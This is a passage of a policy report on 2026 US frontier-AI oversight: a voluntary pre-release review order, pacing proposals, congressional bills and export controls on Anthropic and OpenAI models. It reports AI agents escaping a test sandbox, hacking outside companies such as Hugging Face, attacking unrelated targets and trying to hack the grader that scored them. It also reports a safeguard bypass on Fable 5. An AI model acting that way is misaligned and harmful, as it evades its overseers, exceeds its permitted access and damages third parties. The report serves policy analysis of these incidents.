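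The officials then had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Read literally, the order gives the final decision on this threshold to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials at the Pentagon. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it as also covering the designation of individual models, and contrasts the classified benchmarking with the European Union's AI Act, which publishes its criteria. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, stresses that the decision falls to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

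Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction, but he called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent". He told O'Brien that the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers what the NSA looks for and let developers train their models to score just under the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the director treats every company alike.

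A developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order's stated purposes for the partner stage are "secure innovation" and better protection for critical infrastructure. It does not set a minimum or maximum number of partners, a way to settle disagreements over who they are, or a length for the stage.

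A developer that hands over an unreleased model is trusting officials with valuable secrets. The order therefore makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (theft or leaks by people with authorised access) and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract hackers.

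The order does not set a date for a model's public release, require anyone's approval for it, or attach any consequence to a bad test result. Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, applies to the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, expects courts would quickly block any permit requirement that lacks a statutory basis. However, the clause covers only Section 3, and another provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic ten days after the order.

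### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or heard about the meeting afterwards.

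Representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, went through the document that day with the National Cyber Director's office. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) adds that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, as the White House had not put any one department in charge.

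Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The safeguards during the 30 days would include limits on employees' access to the model, secure storage, and detailed logs of who had used it. Nobody outside the meetings knew which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one.

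The order's text does not exclude open-weight models, but the framework does, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the same day, 5 August, that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

Exempting open models is hard to reconcile with the security argument. A developer can switch off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. One argument for the exemption is that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones that summer, though this holds only as long as they stay behind. Another is that the Chinese companies behind many open models were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA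 review, so a framework that slowed only American open models might send users to Chinese ones.

### An imaginary model, with dates

WIRED and O'Brien both describe the order as giving the government a month with a model before its public release. The text counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, which can make the public's wait much longer. Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready at the end of the summer, and the NSA takes two weeks to classify it:

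- **1 September 2026:** The developer asks whether its model is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for an answer.
- **15 September:** The NSA's director decides that it is, and government testers get access the same day.
- **15 October:** The 30 days end. Banks, utilities and software companies on the agreed list receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
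- **10 December:** After eight weeks with partners, the developer releases the model to the public.

In this example, the public waits 100 days from the developer's first question, and the order's limit covers only 30 of them. The two weeks for an answer are a guess. The eight weeks are based on how long Mythos Preview had already been with selected partners when Trump signed the order.

The wait could also be much shorter. The government might finish early, the model might fall below the threshold, or the developer might release it to the public a day after the partners got it. The order would not prevent that release, even if the testers had found something alarming on 14 October. The testers could warn the company and ask it to wait, but the government would need a different legal power to force a delay.

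A developer might fit the 30 days into its normal schedule by submitting an early version while engineers finish the product. But at the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Later versions are better for testing because a half-trained model may behave differently from the finished one, but reviewing them is more likely to delay the release. Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days. Whether companies can take part without delaying a release, as Sacks claimed, therefore depends on how late in development the government wants to see the model.

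### The clearinghouse and the agencies' own duties

Finding flaws early helps only if someone fixes them. When several powerful models scan the same software, they may find the same flaw repeatedly, and the few people who maintain that software can receive more reports than they can handle. The order told the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, and AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to look for and verify flaws, decide which to fix first, help distribute the patches, and coordinate scanning so that teams don't get in each other's way.

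The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry, because CISA and NIST normally handle software flaws. One told Axios that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice may reflect Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. Funding was also uncertain, because the order relies on existing funds and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

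Most of the order's firm instructions concern the government's own defences. The Congressional Research Service worked out the due dates:

| Duty | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Give priority to defending the Pentagon's networks | Secretary of War | 2 July |
| Issue binding directives on civilian agencies' networks and widen access to defensive AI tools | CISA | 2 July |
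| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | Attorney General | No date |

National security systems are the computers that run intelligence work, military command and weapons. CISA's task extends furthest outside Washington. Under the order, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations could hardly afford to search for flaws on their own, and they would probably be easy targets for an attacker with a Mythos-class model.

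Tech Policy Press objected that under the May draft, people who misuse a model would face criminal prosecution, while the companies that build models would only be invited to take part. The signed order kept this imbalance. An official could answer that hacking was already a crime, whereas a duty on developers would need a new law.

### What the order leaves out

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's order had listed biological weapons alongside cyberattacks, and Trump's own Action Plan had included CAISI testing for both. CAISI can still test for both under its separate agreements with developers, but the classified test, the 30-day window and the partner stage do not apply to biological risk.

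Loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction, is also missing. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from "AI safety", such as making a model's goals match human values, to "AI security", such as protecting systems from attack. Memorandum 11 calls for "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" systems, but only for those that national security agencies adopt. A hacking test might still catch some of the models that worry people most, since hacking skills would help a system escape its operators' control. But the test would measure only a model's abilities, not its inclination to use them.

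The procedure also depends on a planned release. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, for example to write code or help build the next model, has no release date to count back 30 days from. It could ask the NSA for an assessment, but the order gives it no particular reason to. Axios reported limits on employee access, which might restrict internal use for a month if they apply to the developer's own staff, but only once the company has entered the review.

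This gap was already a practical problem when the White House finished the framework. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems on their own. The framework arrived only weeks after such break-ins, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). A review timed to a model's release can come too late to prevent harm that the model does while its developer is still testing it.

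## The case for binding federal law

Critics who find the June 2 order's voluntary review too weak want mandatory tests, a power to block dangerous models, or both. They include AI company executives and staff, outside researchers, and members of both parties in Congress. Their proposals range from a request for technical help to a ban on the most advanced AI. Two of the best-known proposals, the employees' letter of July 2026 and OpenAI's November plan, rely less on new law than the others.

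### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and startups such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei also signed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day.

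The signatories of the frontier lab employee open letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as part of an international effort, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Someone could sign that without thinking a slowdown was already necessary or wanting any particular law. OpenAI's statement was just as conditional. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* as believing that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and as hoping to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz argued that the groundwork had to come first, because governments and companies that start too late will either fail to coordinate or do it by much worse means.

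Two events that summer help explain the letter's timing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

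The "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline is the main reason people inside these companies want the government involved. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals and hardly reduces the risk, because the others carry on. So each keeps going, whatever it expects the others to do. A law that applies to all of them removes that problem within the United States, though not between the United States and other countries.

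### Amodei's call in September

By September Amodei no longer thought having the tools ready was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to start slowing the growth of their models' capabilities, and gave two reasons.

The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

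The second was the Hugging Face incident. By Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way. It is much weaker evidence about how fast their skills will grow or how well defenders will keep up, and the damage estimate depends on both.

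Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that a 2023 open letter called for. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can study. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend.

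The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic only to this step. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

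The companies most need the federal government's help with the second step. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. The main obstacle is probably antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. So even if developers all want to slow down, they may need the government's permission, or an order, to do it together.

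### The November proposal for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model, including its alignment and security, each time they begin training it or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
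- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would stop companies from immediately using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
- To pace the frontier more broadly, the government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

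The government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

Amodei's proposal differs most from the June 2 order in when the duties begin. The first duty he proposes would apply from the start of training rather than shortly before a release, and the speed limit is aimed directly at internal use.

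AI's role in its own development grows by degrees, and the speed limit is an attempt to set a boundary along that range. Anthropic and others have for years used AI to filter data and speed up the calculations on their chips, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future. With a waiting period, officials would have to decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last, but not which research tasks count as self-improvement.

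An earlier Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would have allowed the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company spokesperson said that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Numerical thresholds like these limit officials' discretion less than they seem to, because someone still has to forecast the harm.

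Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. This is compatible with Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism, since one can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now. But it separates him from many of the people who welcomed his essay.

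Amodei also answered Sacks's argument that product liability should discipline developers. He wants regulation in addition to liability, and he thinks a company that obeys the new law should still have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it. Amodei would also let states go further than the federal law in most areas.

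### How much time the waiting period would buy

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimated how far the waiting period would push back two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

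| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with a lot of uncertainty. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so it would probably gain less time.

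Even the generous estimate is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could make such a difference. To gain that much time, the agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait, or most of the delay would have to come from other parts of the law. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer.

The 14-day row matters because Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a wait of that length. It has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial". It may well be for Anthropic's business, but in Lifland's model, a six-week delay to a training run sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research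 continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Lifland agrees with Amodei on risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but supports the blocking power more reluctantly. He expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much these measures can achieve. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks an international agreement. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than hold back each new model until it is proven safe. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's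 idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set an example.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still think it imperative to build smarter AI, for science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender people's control of their own future.

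Under the plan, AI companies would agree on a capability limit and keep their models below it until they could show adequate safeguards. They could then move up to the next limit. Amodei's waiting period instead regulates how soon a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Because the plan is mainly an agreement among companies, they would face the same temptation to defect that led the employees to ask for the government's help. A statute could adopt the same limits and enforce them.

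Any such limit needs a measurement that all the companies accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier, though the limits would be based on it only partly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

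*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of what this training produces. If so, a single number measured at this first stage would track progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal scores, although they show competitors where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Under these measures, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

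Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He uses "loss", which is the logarithm of perplexity and contains the same information. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he thinks the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

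A measure taken before reinforcement learning misses much of what makes a model capable, because that second stage of training is when a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. The measure is also easy to game, and a cap on the first stage would push companies to put more of their effort into the second, where the cap doesn't apply.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on an index of general capability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, particularly because companies under a cap would try much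 harder to improve models by other means.

Kaplan's figures are also evidence against using the threshold of 10^26 training operations in Biden's Order 14110. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that, because better algorithms have improved models more than extra computing power has in recent years. A law with the same threshold would not have covered most of them.

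### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three measures show how differently legislators would use binding law.

| Measure | Sponsors | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers must put advanced models through a testing programme at the Energy Department | No deployment without compliance; fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not law |
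| Senate draft of September 2026 | Senate negotiators | Developers would owe a "duty of care" | Government could block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | No superintelligent AI or systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause on advanced AI development | A legal ban, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced September 2026; not law |

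The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring the testing that CAISI already does by agreement. It defines an advanced model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's figures show the weakness of such a threshold. The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, uses a Reuters report to describe the September draft, which would combine a duty of care with a power to block models before release. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong. The draft would also override state AI laws.

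Sanders and Casar want to stop the most advanced systems from existing, but those systems are hard to define. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in a November headline that their bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI" because of its list of precursor traits. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would face Amodei's problem of where to draw the line, since companies already use AI for much of the routine work of building AI.

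Legislators have also proposed "kill switches", or ways to shut an AI system down. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) mentions them among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. Unlike a test before release or a waiting period, a shutdown power would deal with a model that is already running. It would not help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

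All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation, while Republicans, following Trump, have done little. The public seems to favour some kind of rule. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But people who want guardrails could support anything from a testing programme to a ban.

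### Regulatory capture and small developers

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same charge in 2025, but this time Anthropic was proposing specific duties, so one can ask whom those duties would hurt.

Anthropic's support for a binding law looks suspicious because the law would force rivals to take on burdens that Anthropic has already accepted. It already works with embedded evaluators and is trying out a waiting period. Amodei says he wants governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He regards this as a way to spread good practice, but a company seeking an advantage over its competitors might ask for the same thing.

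Other parts of the proposal don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to shield it from lawsuits and state laws, but Amodei argues against both a liability shield and broad federal preemption of state rules. The speed limit could also hurt the leading companies most. If officials compare each new model with the best in the industry, only a company that moves well ahead has to wait, which gives its rivals time to catch up. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, every company has to wait and the leaders keep their lead. Amodei doesn't specify in his outline which comparison would apply.

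In a related objection, Vance and Sacks both argued in 2025 that small developers cannot afford safety rules. Risk assessments, secure facilities and staff to work with evaluators cost roughly the same for companies of any size, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Supporters can answer that most startups would fall below the law's threshold and be exempt, as they were from Order 14110's reporting duty. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI would take on all the duties at once when it crossed the threshold. Congress could reduce that burden by having government staff run the tests at public expense, as CAISI does now.

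Cato analyst Londoño (2026) doesn't reject all legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londoño calls the rules that many incoming members want "heavy-handed", but thinks the prospect of a presidential veto could push Congress towards lighter ones that still address the main concerns. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a law opposed by Trump would need many Republican votes.

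### How the White House has responded

Stanton reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but his administration has accepted some of what the companies asked for, as voluntary measures.

Embedded evaluators have done best. Amodei writes that the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). The September Joint Commitment is also voluntary. That month, the White House also partly met the employees' request for international work on pacing by taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

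The administration's stated policy, in both its March framework and the June 2 order, runs contrary to compulsory testing and a power to block models. Sacks, who is now only an adviser, made the charge of regulatory capture against the waiting period. OpenAI's limits can begin without the White House if the companies agree among themselves. A ban on superintelligence would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has objected even to a 90-day voluntary review.

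When officials applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June, they used something close to the blocking power that Amodei wants Congress to create, but without the defined process his plan would require.

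## Whether voluntary review is a licence in practice

The June 2 order stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model because White House officials asked it to. Critics on the left and right call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies need government approval to release a model even though no law requires it.

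The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author warned when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval regime, and it treats the events of June as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one".

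The Commerce Department gave Anthropic a legal order under its export control powers, while OpenAI got a request from two White House offices that had no power to punish it for refusing.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute. Late on 12 June, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to stop the company from giving foreigners access to them.

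Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, which covered all foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce cited national security. Anthropic was more specific, saying in a statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

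Researchers regularly find ways round a model's safeguards. Government testers bypassed those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and nobody withdrew that model. The June case presumably differed because of what the safeguards blocked. Fable 5 was a public version of a model from a family known for its hacking skills, so a bypass would have given any customer access to abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

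Some observers suspected that the action was meant to hurt Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes one such reaction. The feud was real, but by Anthropic's account, the report that prompted the action came from Amazon, one of its largest investors. Within two weeks, the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. Officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a company they liked.

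Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. In a letter dated 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's Tom Brown that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model. Anthropic had by then added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. It began restoring access the next day, and Fable 5 came back gradually. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as cleared for release to US organisations, a narrower group than Lutnick's letter alone would have allowed.

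In the letter, Commerce also reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as the law firm Spencer Fane points out. The letter did not define which changes would count, promise any procedure, or set a standard for other developers. Anthropic's business customers got no notice when the controls began and could not influence how they ended.

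### How export controls reach a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Customers type in questions or have their software send them through an API (a connection between programs), and they get answers back. The model never leaves the data centre, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported anything.

American export law, however, defines an export broadly. It covers sending controlled technology abroad, physically or electronically, and revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call such a disclosure a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague there who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, their employer may need a licence.

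The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that a company might have to block API calls that let foreigners use a controlled model. It said the company might also be making a deemed export if a foreign employee or contractor can use the model, even indirectly through an internal tool or automated agent.

Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have needed to know the citizenship of everyone who used the models, including staff at American companies that used a single business account. A credit card or billing address doesn't show citizenship, and wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The order covered only foreigners, but Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, rather than try to separate them by nationality.

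It is less clear that using a hosted model is an export at all. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out remote computing power was not in itself an export, because the provider shipped no software or technology to the customer. Anthropic could have argued that its customers likewise receive answers, not the model. Commerce could reply that some answers, such as working code for breaking into a computer, are themselves sensitive technology. That reply is strongest for a model with weak safeguards and advanced hacking capabilities, which is how the government apparently saw Fable 5.

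Commerce could act so quickly because Anthropic still controlled the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that, for open-weight models, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Export controls give a government the most power over companies that keep their models closed.

For 18 days, Anthropic literally needed a licence to serve foreign nationals, though not to release a model. A developer able to verify every user's citizenship could have kept selling to Americans without one.

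### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

On 25 June, news broke that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to give its next model only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. In April, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more organisations, but the first users already had that model.

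OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day as a preview for about 20 companies. Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said such vetting should not become the long-term norm. It went along with the vetting because it thought this was the best way to a wider release.

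Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of companies. OpenAI's launch post said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which may mean only that OpenAI told officials who the partners were. Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said the government had to clear customers first. If so, officials were deciding which companies could buy a commercial product, a power normally associated with licensing.

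CAISI ran the tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI said the government supported its plan for a broad launch as long as the extra testing raised no concerns. The company announced the launch late on 7 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), and the clearance became public on 8 July. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

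OpenAI waited for a government decision before releasing the model. The Center for American Progress argues that this clearance formalised a practice of government approval, but "formalised" is too strong, because the "green light" it cites is Axios's description of the decision, not a legal document.

### Comparison with the 30-day window

Neither case followed the voluntary framework, which the administration did not finish until August. OpenAI noted that companies and officials were working without the standards the June 2 order had called for. Comparing the two cases with the order's design is still useful.

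| | June 2 order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the restriction begins | Developer offers early access | Commerce imposes export controls three days after release | White House offices ask for a limited launch |
| Review before partners get the model | Up to 30 days | Not part of the June action | About a month of previews |
| Who can use it in the meantime | Trusted partners chosen jointly | No customers after the shutdown | About 20 companies |
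| Length of the restriction | No limit on the partner stage | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | 13 days until general release |
| Legal force | None | Export licence requirement | None |

The release of GPT-5.6 was close to a trial run of the order's procedure. The government had access for about a month, followed by selected partners and then the public. The main difference was that OpenAI had planned to skip the partner stage, and the White House asked it not to. If the administration had counted its 30 days from the first preview, they would have been almost over when the limited launch began. The order's lack of a limit on the partner stage matters because that stage can further delay public release, in this case by 13 days.

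The Fable case does not fit the order's procedure, because Commerce acted when the public already had the model, and the 30-day window is for finding problems before anyone outside the company and the government has it. A developer that had finished the review could face the same kind of action if someone found a bypass a week after launch, because the order leaves agencies' other powers in place.

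### What the law allows

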